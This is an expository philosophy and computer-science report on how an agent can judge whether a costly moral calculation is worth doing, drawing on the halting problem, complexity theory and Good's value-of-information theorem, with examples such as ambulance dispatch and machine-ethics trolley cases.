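# How an Agent Can Know Whether a Moral Calculation Is Worth Doing

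## The problem stated as an argument

Working out what one ought to do takes time and resources, so an agent with a limited supply of both has to decide how much working out to do. For example, a program that dispatches ambulances might have one vehicle free and two callers waiting, an elderly man with chest pain and a cyclist who has hit her head. A quick rule of thumb puts the man first. The program can send him the ambulance now, or it can keep both callers waiting for a minute while it uses the symptoms, ages, traffic data and past cases in its memory to work out who needs the vehicle more. If the longer calculation sends the ambulance to the cyclist, and she would otherwise have died, the minute was worth spending. If it also chooses the man, he has waited a minute for nothing. The program seems unable to find out which will happen without running the calculation. A doctor choosing between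 two patients would face the same problem.

In this report, a *moral computation* is any process, in a person or a machine, that works out from given information what ought to be done. Ringing the cyclist's companion to ask whether she was conscious would not count, because the program would be collecting a new fact. During the minute in the example, it only draws conclusions from facts it already has. Both activities take time, but spending time on drawing conclusions is odder, because in one sense the agent has everything it needs at the start.

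The *default action* is what the agent would do if it stopped deliberating now, which in the example is to send the ambulance to the man. The *expected value* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The *value of computation* is how much a computation is expected to improve the action chosen after it, minus the losses from computing. These losses include electricity and processor time, but in urgent moral cases most of the loss comes from delay, which often affects people other than those doing the computing.

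*The Consequentialist Judgment Paradox* (Ionescu, 2025) defines consequentialism as the view that the morality of an action depends on its consequences. *Act consequentialism* applies that test to each act separately, so the right act is the available one with the best consequences (or, in many versions, the best expected consequences). This view makes the dispatch problem acute because spending a minute on calculation is also an act with consequences, and the theory applies to it as much as to the choice of patient. Agents who follow duties or rules also face the problem whenever it takes effort to work out what a rule requires.

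*Machine ethics* is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) introduces it with the case of a driverless train that might have to choose in a split second between two tracks with people on both.

### The argument

In numbered steps the problem runs as follows.

1. An agent should perform a costly moral computation only if its benefit exceeds its cost.
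2. The benefit depends on the result of the computation.
3. The agent cannot know the result without performing the computation.
4. So the agent learns whether to compute only after it has paid the cost.

Premise 1 treats computing as one more thing the agent could do. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the philosopher Schwarz describes someone at a fork in the road who can go left, go right, or sit down and calculate the expected utilities (utility measures how much the person cares about an outcome). He regards each of these as a genuine option. If calculating is an option, it has to be judged against the others on its merits. The premise also assumes that the harm of delay and the benefit of a better choice fit on one scale, so that a minute's delay for one patient can be weighed against a better choice between the two. Some moral theories are incompatible with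 that assumption, but the argument needs only the weaker one that some delays are too long for the improvement they bring.

A little notation shows why the benefit depends on the result. Let V(d) be the value of the default action, V(r) the value of the action that the computation recommends, and C the cost. The net benefit is then

V(r) − V(d) − C.

When the computation recommends the default action, r and d are the same, so the first two terms cancel and leave −C. Apart from side benefits, such as practice for the next case or a record to show an inquest, a computation is worth doing only if it changes what the agent does and the change is an improvement greater than C. A calculation that contains a mistake may move the ambulance away from the person who needed it, in which case the agent has lost the minute spent calculating and also made a worse choice.

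Premise 3, that the agent cannot know the result without performing the computation, looks close to a truism if "the result" means the exact answer, since an agent who already knew that answer would have no reason to compute it. The premise is much less plausible if "the result" means anything that bears on the benefit, because an agent can know a good deal about an answer before computing it. Someone who has not yet multiplied 3,127 by 4,891 can tell that the product is odd and lies between 12 million and 20 million. The dispatch program might likewise already have the information that its longer calculation seldom overturns the rule of thumb when one caller has chest pain.

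The argument also has a gap. Premise 1 sets a condition on the computation but none on what the agent knows, so an agent who computed on a whim would meet it if the computation turned out to be worth doing. Step 4 is a problem only if we add that the agent should be able to know *before* computing that the condition holds. This requirement is reasonable enough, since a rule that nobody can apply in time is not much help in choosing. It also creates most of the difficulty, because "know" can be read in a stronger or weaker sense.

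The obvious reply to step 4 is that the agent can estimate the benefit without knowing it. The argument then continues.

5. Estimating the benefit of a computation is itself a computation, and it has a cost.
6. By premise 1, the agent should make the estimate only if the benefit of estimating exceeds its cost.
7. The benefit of estimating depends on what the estimate turns out to be, which the agent does not know until it has made it.

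The second stage threatens a regress, in which deciding requires deciding how to decide. Schwarz calls such a series clearly absurd as a description of how people choose. That leaves open how the series stops, and whether it stops at a sensible point. Estimates can still be useful even if steps 5 to 7 are true. An estimate that takes a hundredth of a second, made before a calculation that takes a minute, can be wrong quite often and still save time overall. But the second stage does show that estimation itself takes some time or effort.

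### What "know it is worth doing" can mean

On the most demanding reading, the agent has to know the *actual benefit*, meaning that this computation, on this occasion, will improve the action enough to justify the time and other resources it uses. Premises 2 and 3 are strongest on this reading, because the net benefit depends on which action the computation recommends, and the program generally cannot predict that. Step 4, if anything, understates the difficulty, since the agent may not learn the actual benefit even after finishing the computation. Suppose the minute's work ends with the recommendation to send the ambulance to the cyclist, and she lives. To know whether the computation was worth doing, the program would also need to know what would have happened to both patients if it had sent the ambulance to the man, which nobody observes.

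The doubtful part of the argument is therefore premise 1, or rather the demand that the agent know in advance that its condition holds. Hardly any sensible choice meets that standard. A householder who buys fire insurance learns only at the end of the year whether it paid out more than it cost, but she still had a way to decide whether to buy it. If an agent had to know the actual benefit of computing before she did it, she would have to know the same about most other acts under uncertainty, and moral computation would present no special problem.

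A weaker demand is that the agent have a *justified expectation*, meaning good grounds for believing that the benefit, averaged over the possible results by probability, exceeds whatever is lost by doing the computation. Premise 2 fails under this demand, because the expected benefit depends on which results the computation might produce, how likely each is, and how much each would improve on the default action, rather than on which result it will in fact produce. Premise 3 can still be true, but it no longer supports the conclusion, since an agent may have good information about the odds without knowing the result. If the ambulance service has logs of several thousand earlier calls, it may be able to learn from them how often the extra minute changed the destination and how much better the new destination tended to be.

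Premise 1 is most attractive as advice on this reading, but this reading does not support step 4. Anyone who accepts premise 1 because it sounds like ordinary prudence, and premise 3 because nobody can know the answer before working it out, has probably understood "benefit" as expected benefit in premise 1 and as actual benefit in premise 3. Once the two meanings are separated, the first stage of the argument fails.

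The repair solves only part of the problem. Some process has to produce the expectation, and steps 5 to 7 apply to that process too. The logs help only to the extent that the present call resembles the earlier ones, and judging the resemblance also takes work. The probabilities raise a further puzzle. The result of the calculation already follows from what the program has in memory, and the standard theory of rational belief does not allow uncertainty about what follows from one's own information. As Schwarz points out, an agent who fitted that theory perfectly would already know the answer.

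Another way to relax the demand is to look for a *justified policy*, a general rule about when to compute that someone has good grounds for adopting. The agent then needs no estimate for the case in hand. The ambulance service might instruct its program to take the extra minute whenever both callers are conscious and breathing normally, and otherwise to send the vehicle at once. The program applies the rule without estimating whether the extra minute will be worth the delay in this case. The people who wrote the rule did consider a similar question, but they did so when no patient was waiting, and their work can be reused for every later call.

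Step 6 is doubtful here because it assumes that premise 1 must govern each occasion separately. Premise 1 is also doubtful if it is about single computations. A good policy will permit some wasteful computations and forbid some that would have saved a life, but it may still do better than any attempt to judge cases one by one. According to *Consequentialism and Decision Procedures*, many consequentialists deny that their theory requires constant calculation, and take it to recommend deciding in whatever way will lead to the best outcome. The same work adds that this reply might commit a consequentialist to giving up calculation altogether, which is further than most who offer it mean to go. The problem of justification also remains at the level of the policy, because whoever wrote it had to decide how long to study the logs before settling on a rule.

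### Neighbouring problems

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates sets out a dilemma about inquiry. A person cannot inquire into what he knows, since he already knows it, and he cannot inquire into what he does not know, since he does not know what to look for. Premise 3 resembles this dilemma because in both cases ignorance of the answer seems to block the search for it. But the obstacle in the *Meno* is to inquiring at all, or to recognising the answer when one finds it. The dispatch program can do both, because it has a well-defined question and a procedure that ends by naming one of two callers. A complete solution to Meno's paradox would therefore not help it determine whether to run that procedure.

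The economist Kenneth Arrow came closer in 1962, when he remarked that a buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and that by then he has acquired it without paying. Here too the value depends on the content. But Arrow was describing a market, where a seller knows what the information is and can offer a sample, a guarantee or a good reputation. Nobody has the result of a computation that has not yet run, so nobody can vouch for it. Arrow's buyer can also keep his money after seeing the information, whereas the dispatch program has already used its minute by the time it has a result.

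*Cluelessness* is the worry that an act's consequences continue for centuries, that the distant ones may outweigh the near ones, and that we have no idea what the distant ones are. If the man with chest pain lives, he will change the lives of people who will change the lives of others. More calculation does not obviously help, because the agent's information does not contain the missing facts. In steps 1 to 4, by contrast, the agent could learn what it needs by computing, but doing so would take time and other resources. Both problems can arise in the same case. Allen and colleagues write that key ethical principles appear computationally intractable because any action has essentially limitless consequences. The number of consequences lengthens the calculation, and the agent is also clueless because it cannot foresee most of them. If cluelessness goes deep enough, it also lowers the benefit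 of computing, since the agent would learn little about which act is best even from a finished calculation.

Ionescu's paradox is easy to confuse with the present problem because it also concerns judging whether to judge. He imagines an agent that rates acts as moral or immoral, connected to a device that does something terrible whenever the rating is "moral" and something good whenever it is "immoral". Someone then asks the agent whether its own act of judging is moral. If it answers yes, the judging has a terrible effect and was wrong; if it answers no, the judging has a good effect and was right. Ionescu concludes that consequentialist theories are contradictory, or leave some acts undecidable, or must exclude judgments that refer to themselves. He also grants that the paradox disappears if the judge is causally separated from the world in which the acts take place, which suggests that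 it shows more about the judge's position than about the acts. The paradox doesn't depend on the time or resources that judging takes. A judge with unlimited computation would still face it, but would have no difficulty with the ambulance case, where no device makes the outcome contradict the verdict.

The problem in steps 1 to 7 does not seem to have a settled name. "Computability paradox" would be a poor one, partly because the premises put the agent in an awkward position without leading to a contradiction. Computability theory is also about a different question, namely what a procedure can work out at all, given unlimited time and memory. Its best-known negative result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. The dispatch program's calculation stops after a minute and gives an answer. But the program starts without a prediction of whether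 that answer will be worth the wait, and a faster processor would shorten the wait without supplying the prediction.

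## What computability and complexity theory show

Theorems in computability theory and complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory computations take) come close to proving premise 3, that an agent cannot know the result of a computation without performing it. They rule out certain shortcuts, and several writers on machine ethics have drawn large conclusions from them. The theorems support one version of premise 3, which concerns methods that must give the right answer for every possible program. An agent deciding whether to think for another minute rarely needs such a method.

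### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, often because of a loop with no exit. The *halting problem* is to find a single procedure for correctly determining whether any given program will finish on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if, like this one, no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

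Running a program and watching it will eventually identify every program that halts, but never one that runs forever, as Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A watcher who sees the program halt at step 5,000 can answer yes, but a watcher whose program is still running can never answer no, because it might stop at a later step. The hard part is to establish in a finite time that a program will not stop.

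Turing's result covers every other method too. To prove it, suppose we had a halting tester that was always correct. We could then write a contrary program that uses it. The contrary program reads the text of some program P, much as a compiler does, and uses the tester to check whether P would halt if given its own text as data. The contrary program then loops forever if the tester outputs yes and stops at once if it outputs no.

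When the contrary program is given its own text, it halts if the tester's output is that it will run for ever, and runs for ever if the output is that it will halt. The tester is wrong either way, so no tester can always be right. The argument does not depend on how the tester works, so a more sophisticated one would also fail.

### A computation that changes the choice only if a program halts

Turing's result extends to the question of whether a computation would change an agent's choice. This question matters more to the ambulance dispatcher than whether the calculation will halt, because the dispatcher's calculation always does. A computation is usually worth doing only if it would change the choice, so a general test for this would be very useful. The following steps show that no such test exists.

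1. Take any program B and any data y for it to run on.
2. Fix a default action d and an alternative r. Write a moral computation M that simulates B running on y, one step at a time. If B halts, M recommends r. Until then M recommends nothing, and the agent stays with d.
3. M therefore changes the agent's choice if B halts on y, and otherwise leaves it alone.
4. Suppose there were a general test that took any moral computation and always answered correctly whether it would change the agent's choice. Anyone who wanted to know whether B halts on y could write M, which is a mechanical task, and apply the test to it.
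5. The test would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such test.

A promise can raise the same difficulty as M, which may look too artificial to count as moral. Suppose a woman has promised a hospital a thousand pounds if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Let B check these even numbers in order and halt if it finds an exception. Whether she owes the money depends on whether B halts, and she already has all the information that settles it. But if there is no exception, she will never learn from running B that she owes nothing.

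The proof concerns whether a computation would change the choice. Whether the computation is worth doing is a different question when delay reduces the value of the outcome. Suppose the alternative can be better than the default by at most 100 units of value, and each step of computing reduces the value of the outcome by at least 0.01 units. A computation still running after 10,000 steps has lost at least as much value as it could gain. The agent can therefore find out whether any given program is worth running by running it for 10,000 steps and looking at what it has recommended, provided the agent can put a value on the recommendation. This makes the question decidable, but the method uses up the time the agent hoped to save.

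### The same question with a deadline

Most urgent moral decisions have a deadline. If the agent must act after T steps, it needs to know only whether the program will recommend a change within T steps, and it can always find out by running the program for T steps. The agent would like a method that gives the same answer in far fewer steps.

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, rules out such a method if it must be right for every program. The theorem is roughly that computers can solve some problems in T steps but not in substantially fewer. Predicting what arbitrary programs will do within T steps is one of these problems, as a variant of Turing's argument shows.

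Suppose a fast predictor could take any program and its data and correctly predict, in far fewer than T steps, whether the program will recommend a change within T steps. We could then write a contrary program that reads the text of a program P and uses the predictor to find out what P would recommend on reading its own text. The contrary program recommends the default action if the predictor predicts a change, and a change if it doesn't. Because the predictor is fast, the contrary program finishes within T steps. When it receives its own text, it does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor is wrong.

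The words "far fewer" are needed because the contrary program uses a few steps of its own to copy and to reverse the answer, so the argument does not exclude small savings. In the exact theorem, T also grows with the length of the input. For inputs of any one length, all the answers could in principle be computed beforehand and stored in a table, and looking one up might take much less time than running the program. A complete table would be impractically large for all but tiny programs. A short table covering the most common emergencies is feasible, and an ambulance service's written protocol is roughly such a table.

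### What the theorems leave open

Both proofs show that *for every method there is a program on which it fails*. Premise 3 needs something closer to the claim that *there is a program on which every method fails*, which does not follow. For any single yes-or-no question, some program gives the right answer, because one program prints "yes" and another prints "no". This helps little if the agent does not know which program is right, but it shows that undecidability is a property of classes of questions, never of a single question.

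A related limit is that an agent who accepts only what follows from a fixed list of true axioms will be unable to prove that some particular program runs forever, even though it does. If the axioms were enough to prove this for every program that never stops, the agent could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching through all possible proofs that it never stops. The agent might still adopt further axioms, or have good reasons short of proof to believe that the program runs forever.

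Predicting whether a program will stop is much easier for restricted classes of program. Englert and colleagues mention that the text of a Pascal program with no "goto" and no "while" loops is enough to certify that it will stop. It is also common for a program to be able to reach the answer without finishing the full calculation. Suppose the dispatcher's longer calculation adds up forty scores for each caller, each between 0 and 5, and the caller with the higher total gets the ambulance. If the man is ahead by 60 points after thirty scores, the last ten can shift the difference by at most 50, so the program can stop there and choose him. Such shortcuts don't work on the contrary programs in the proofs because those programs contain a copy of the predictor and reverse its verdict, but a calculation about chest pain and traffic has no such component.

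The theorems also concern methods that are never wrong, so they are compatible with a predictor that is correct for 95 per cent of the calls an ambulance service receives. Englert and colleagues warn that "most cases" is hard to define here, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion on which a method succeeds can depend on how one encodes them. This is an obstacle to a general theory of typical programs, but it matters less to the ambulance service, which can count how often a method succeeded on the calls it received. The theorems therefore pose little problem for an agent who wants only a justified expectation.

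### A suspicious engineer and a military drone

Englert and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that no robot can always act morally, even when a right action exists and the robot has all the relevant information. Their argument uses four versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley threatens people on a track. In the first, a bystander can divert the trolley from a group of children only by sending it towards some workmen, and neither choice is simply right. In the second, a villain at the switch is apparently about to direct the trolley at the workmen, and a distant observer can stop her only by shooting. But she is about to change her mind, so the shot would injure her for nothing. In the third, the villain pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move, which the observer doesn't know.

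People and machines are equally helpless in these cases, because either there is no right choice or the agent lacks the facts needed to identify it. The fourth case has neither problem. The villain, who has supposedly reformed, has built an automatic control for the switch, and she delivers it in person with its source code. A robot must hold her if any input would make her software send a trolley on to a track reserved for workmen. Otherwise, it must release her and let her install the control. The robot has the source code, which determines the right answer, but no algorithm gives the right answer for all the software she might have written.

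Englert and colleagues show that a robot cannot always spot dangerous software, even if the engineer promises that the software's running time never exceeds a fixed multiple of the length of its input, plus a constant, which rules out endless loops. Their proof takes an arbitrary program B with its data and builds switch software around it. On an input of length n, the software simulates the first n steps of B. If B halts within those steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workmen, and otherwise it stops harmlessly. Each run is short, but a disastrous input exists exactly when B eventually halts. A robot that could always spot dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

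This result is stronger than the claim that moral questions are complicated, because it shows that information can determine what ought to be done even when no procedure can work out the answer in every such case. It applies only if the robot must judge any possible software, on infinitely many inputs, with certainty and with no limit on how long it may hold the engineer. Englert and colleagues deliberately left out a time limit and remark that adding one would only make the robot's task harder. A limit does make it harder for the robot to be right every time, but it also guarantees that the robot acts. After two days, say, the robot could release the engineer without installing her software, an option that the story excludes by tying release to installation.

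Their own recommendations support this. They would require manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is a finite mechanical task. An inspector who rejects any software submitted without a proof will turn away some harmless software but will always reach a verdict.

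A time limit answers Passamonti (2024), *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, even more directly. Passamonti criticises machines that reason from general moral principles inferred from data about human conduct. He imagines a drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft at a military base. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. After it has settled on the strike, a group of civilians gathers near the target, apparently as human shields, and the drone has to reconsider. If it never finishes reconsidering, the existing order stands and it strikes without having reached a new decision. Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would certify that the drone will always reach a new decision. He argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible, and that an agent that may fail to decide is not a moral agent.

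The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the drone's makers need a guarantee about only one program, which they can design themselves. They could give the drone two seconds to reconsider and have it abort the mission if it has not reached a verdict by then. It would then always act in time, and nobody would need to predict whether its reasoning would end. The drone is dangerous because its default action is to strike. Passamonti could reply that aborting when a timer runs out is not a moral judgement about the civilians. But the makers' decision to have it abort would be such a judgement, and they could make it after long reflection, with nobody in danger.

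Passamonti extends his conclusion to any system that learns its principles from data, including neural networks, partly because nobody can tell by inspecting such a system how it will behave in new situations. This opacity is a serious problem, but it is separate from the halting problem. A neural network of fixed size that performs a fixed number of operations for each output always finishes, even if nobody understands how it works. Its answer may well be terrible, but the halting problem concerns only whether a computation finishes.

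He also holds that a human operator in the same position would always decide, even if only to carry on. The mathematics does not support this exemption for people. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's reasoning, then no method can predict correctly, for every such reasoner and every question, whether the reasoning will end. Anyone who claims that a computer could not simulate it has to show why, and the drone story does not. Englert and colleagues make no claim either way about the human guard. In practice people do stop deliberating, because they get tired or because somebody tells them that time is up. That is also a time limit, and an officer who is still undecided when the missile lands has done no better than the drone.

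### Rice's theorem and the speed of a moral machine

Writers who want a more general result than Turing's sometimes cite *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem may seem to imply that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is moral.

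Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to being moral. The theorem covers only traits that depend on nothing but inputs and outputs. The number of internal states is not such a trait, because two programs can compute the same thing with different numbers of states, and it is easy to decide whether a program has exactly ten. Speed is not such a trait either, since a programmer can slow a program down with idle loops without changing its outputs. Fox conjectures that a moral machine must work within some time limit. He describes an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of pensioners. A machine that nearly always deliberates too long in such cases would not deserve to be called moral, whatever it eventually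 recommended. If that is right, being moral depends on more than inputs and outputs, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox's main target is a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which used the theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is safely contained.

Rice's theorem alone cannot show that it is undecidable whether a moral calculation is worth doing. The theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behavior, and the value of a calculation can also depend on how long it takes. Two programs that give the same moral advice may differ in value if one takes a second and the other an hour.

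Fox has removed one argument for undecidability without showing that the question is decidable, and he says explicitly that it remains open. The engineer's fast software gives a reason to doubt that it is decidable. Suppose a moral machine is one that answers within a set time limit and never performs a certain forbidden act on any input. Englert and colleagues' construction then shows, without using Rice's theorem, that no procedure can always recognise moral machines. Even when a time limit makes it possible to determine what a machine does on one input, it can remain impossible to determine what it does on all possible inputs.

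### Problems that take too long

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) illustrates this with a customer at a salad bar who rates the taste of each ingredient from −10 to +10. She could take everything with a high rating, which requires looking at each ingredient only once. But she might then combine sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which she likes separately and finds disgusting together. To be sure of the best salad, she would have to consider every combination. With n ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so 30 ingredients give 1,073,741,823 possible salads. Imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

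Thinking faster helps only a little, because each extra ingredient doubles the work. An agent that checked a billion salads a second would need 13 days for a bar with 50 ingredients and about 37 years for one with 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, evidently a slip.) Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is *intractable* if it is solvable in principle but every method takes more than polynomial time.

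The salad bar also shows that an agent can sometimes know that a computation is not worth doing without knowing anything about its result. The customer can work out in a few seconds that the computation would take 34 years, which is more than any salad is worth. In the earlier notation, if the cost C is certain to exceed the largest possible value of V(r) − V(d), the agent can reject the computation whatever it would have recommended. Premise 3 is true of the customer, since she does not know which salad is best. Step 4, the claim that an agent learns whether to compute only after doing the computation, is false of her, even on the demanding reading that requires knowledge of the actual benefit.

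Stenseke applies this kind of analysis to moral theories. For consequentialism, he first gives the agent an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reports the value of an action's outcome in one step, so the agent doesn't have to predict outcomes and only has to find the best option. He then lets the agent combine actions into plans, and finally removes the oracle. His main results follow.

| What the agent must find | What the agent has to go on | Time needed, or complexity class |
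|---|---|---|
| The best of n single actions | An oracle for the value of each action | Grows in proportion to n |
| The best plan of at most two different actions | An oracle for the value of each plan | Grows with n² |
| The best plan of up to n different actions, where order makes no difference | The same oracle | Grows with 2ⁿ |
| The best plan of up to n different actions, where order matters | The same oracle | Grows with n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) |
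| The exact probability of an event | A network of causes and their probabilities | NP-hard |
| The best policy when the agent sees only part of its situation, over a finite period | Probabilities for what each action leads to and what the agent will observe | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, over an unlimited future | The same probabilities | Undecidable |

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of them. The last row of the table shows another source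 of undecidability. If consequences matter without any limit in time and the agent cannot see everything that matters, no algorithm finds the best policy in every case.

Stenseke finds that rule-following agents face tractability problems too. He traces these to the generality of rules, situations in which the outcome depends on other agents' choices, logical inference, and the meaning of moral terms. Machines that acquire virtues by learning face similar problems, since learning is itself computationally demanding. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

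### Comparing duties with consequences

If some moral theories take less computation to apply than others, an agent short of time might have a reason to prefer them. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three theories and analysed how long each condition takes to check. Reynolds found that hedonism was less complex than consequentialism and deontology, the view that certain duties or kinds of act matter in themselves. Consequentialism and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes.

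Deontology looks much easier to compute when the theories are formalised in a different way. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, uses methods from automated planning, in which a computer looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The paper adds a moral value for each action and each fact, then defines when a whole plan is permissible. Under its deontological principle, no action in the plan may have a negative value, which an agent can check by going through the plan once. Under its utilitarian principle, the final situation must be at least as good as every other situation the agent could have reached. Comparing these situations directly may take a very long time, because twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a million situations.

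Lindner and colleagues' principle of doing no harm is hard to check in another way. If a plan ends with something bad, the principle permits the plan only if the bad thing would still happen whichever action or combination of actions were left out. Otherwise, the plan helped to cause it. A plan with ten actions has 1,023 versions with at least one action left out. In the ordinary trolley case, where pulling a lever saves five people and kills one, the deontological and utilitarian principles both permit pulling the lever, since Lindner and colleagues give the pulling itself a neutral value. The do-no-harm principle forbids it, because the one man would have lived if nobody had pulled the lever.

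The deontological check is quick largely because someone has already decided which actions are bad in themselves. In a second case, the agent can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge, and Lindner and colleagues assign the push a value of −1 before the check begins. Working out that value from a general rule about how to treat people might take a great deal of reasoning. A ranking of moral theories by difficulty can therefore change depending on whether the input includes such values or the agent must work them out. Checking a plan is also a different task from finding one, and Stenseke notes that many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete even without moral considerations. These comparisons therefore give little support to the idea that an agent short of time should switch from evaluating consequences to checking duties, though they do support doing some of the moral reasoning beforehand.

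### Perfect machines and good-enough ones

Stenseke uses "perfect moral machine" to mean, roughly, one that fully satisfies its theory's ideal, which for a consequentialist is to find the best option every time. His results mostly concern exact solutions and the *worst case*, meaning the hardest input of a given size. He is careful not to conclude too much from them. An exponential method is not a problem if the input is sure to stay small. Four possible actions give only 15 plans to consider, or 64 if the order of the actions matters. His trolley example has a network of eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday and whether the operators are stressed. That makes 256 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. Some problems are slow only when one particular feature of the input is large. Also, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n counts as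 tractable, even though it is far too slow to use.

The number of options can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Ten ambulances can be sent to ten callers, one to each, in 3,628,800 ways. If the value of sending an ambulance to a caller does not depend on where the others go, standard methods find the best assignment in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of ambulances. Stenseke's long plans are so hard because he allows a plan's value to depend on its parts in any way. Whether real moral problems are like that is an empirical question. Some probably are, since two medicines that each help a patient can kill her in combination.

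Settling for an option that is "good enough" is only sometimes easier than finding the best one. If good enough means reaching a fixed level of value, and that level can lie anywhere, the problem may be almost as hard as finding the optimum. An agent with a fast method for deciding whether any option reaches a given level could find the value of the best option by testing higher and lower levels. If good enough means being close to the best, some intractable problems have fast methods that guarantee a solution within a known distance of the optimum. Stenseke replies that somebody then has to justify the distance. He imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best available approximation reaches only 50. For networks of causes, even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard in general, and the restrictions that make it tractable may not fit the world the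 network is supposed to describe.

Complexity may also limit what we can ask of people. Stenseke proposes the *Moral Tractability Thesis* to apply complexity results to human morality. He reasons that if human moral thinking has to be tractable, these results narrow down the problems that a person who follows a given theory can reasonably be expected to solve. He meant a billion salads a second as a generous estimate of what a brain working in parallel might check, but even at that rate a bar with 60 ingredients offers too many. How well this reasoning applies to people depends on whether they try to solve such problems exactly, which they seldom seem to do.

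Deciding whether to keep computing requires less than either version of "good enough." To continue, the agent needs to expect an improvement over the default action that justifies the time and effort of finding it, however far the default is from the best action. The customer at the salad bar can start with three ingredients she knows go well together, imagine adding a fourth, and stop when the people behind her start to complain. She will never learn whether one of the other billion salads was better. A dispatcher who compares the usual assignment with two or three alternatives is in the same position. The impossibility of a perfect moral machine is no objection to either approach, but both people still need grounds for expecting that the next comparison will justify the wait.

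## The expected value of a computation

The main reply to steps 1 to 4 of the argument is that an agent needs only a justified expectation of the benefit, which she can have in advance. Decision theorists first showed this for observations, where an agent can often tell beforehand that she ought to look before acting. The same reasoning applies to computation once the agent subtracts the value of the resources it uses.

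### Good's theorem on free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early form of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s without publishing it.

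The proof, as given by Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares choosing now with choosing after an observation. An agent who chooses now must take one act whatever the observation would have shown, so the best she can get is the highest average that any single act achieves across the possible results. If she looks first, she can take a different act after each result, and she gets the average of the highest values. Let g(k, j) be the utility of act j when the result is k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

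Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The expected value of the act an agent chooses after seeing a computation's result cannot be lower than that of the act she would choose without it, because she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. It is higher whenever some result with positive probability would make another act better.

The theorem is about expected value, so a true observation can still leave someone worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the case of a person who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so she would stay in. She then learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes, but the day is windy and she gets only 6. Looking still had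 a higher expected value than not looking, provided it would tell her whether it was raining. There was a 2/3 chance that she would go out, with an expected value of 10, and a 1/3 chance that she would stay in and get 8, for an average of about 9.3.

Good's proof also has conditions, which Skyrms lists. The agent must expect to revise her beliefs properly and then to choose the best act, and the observation must not change the acts available to her. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A dispatcher breaks this condition whenever she waits, because sending an ambulance in a minute is a different act from sending it now. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as a sign of how things already stand. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*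 calls the general conclusion clearly false.

### From looking to computing

Good used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through thinking alone. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem extends to them, since the proof does not depend on what causes the change of mind. The proof does require the agent to regard the change as learning: she must now be 80 per cent confident that the cyclist is in more danger, on the supposition that she will end up 80 per cent confident of it. Her present probability is therefore the average of the probabilities she might end up with.

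This gives premise 3 a different role. If the agent already knew where the calculation would lead, her probabilities could not change and the calculation would be worthless to her. In Skyrms's words, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." Ignorance of the result is therefore a condition of a computation's having any value. (Whether an agent can coherently be ignorant of what follows from her own information is a separate difficulty.)

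Pettigrew treats reasoning and collecting evidence as competing uses of the same time. He adapts an example about a glazier who is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building when she overhears someone describing the symptoms of a stroke. If she stopped to think, she could work out what was wrong and how to help. She can compare the expected value of thinking with that of counting, and in this case she should think.

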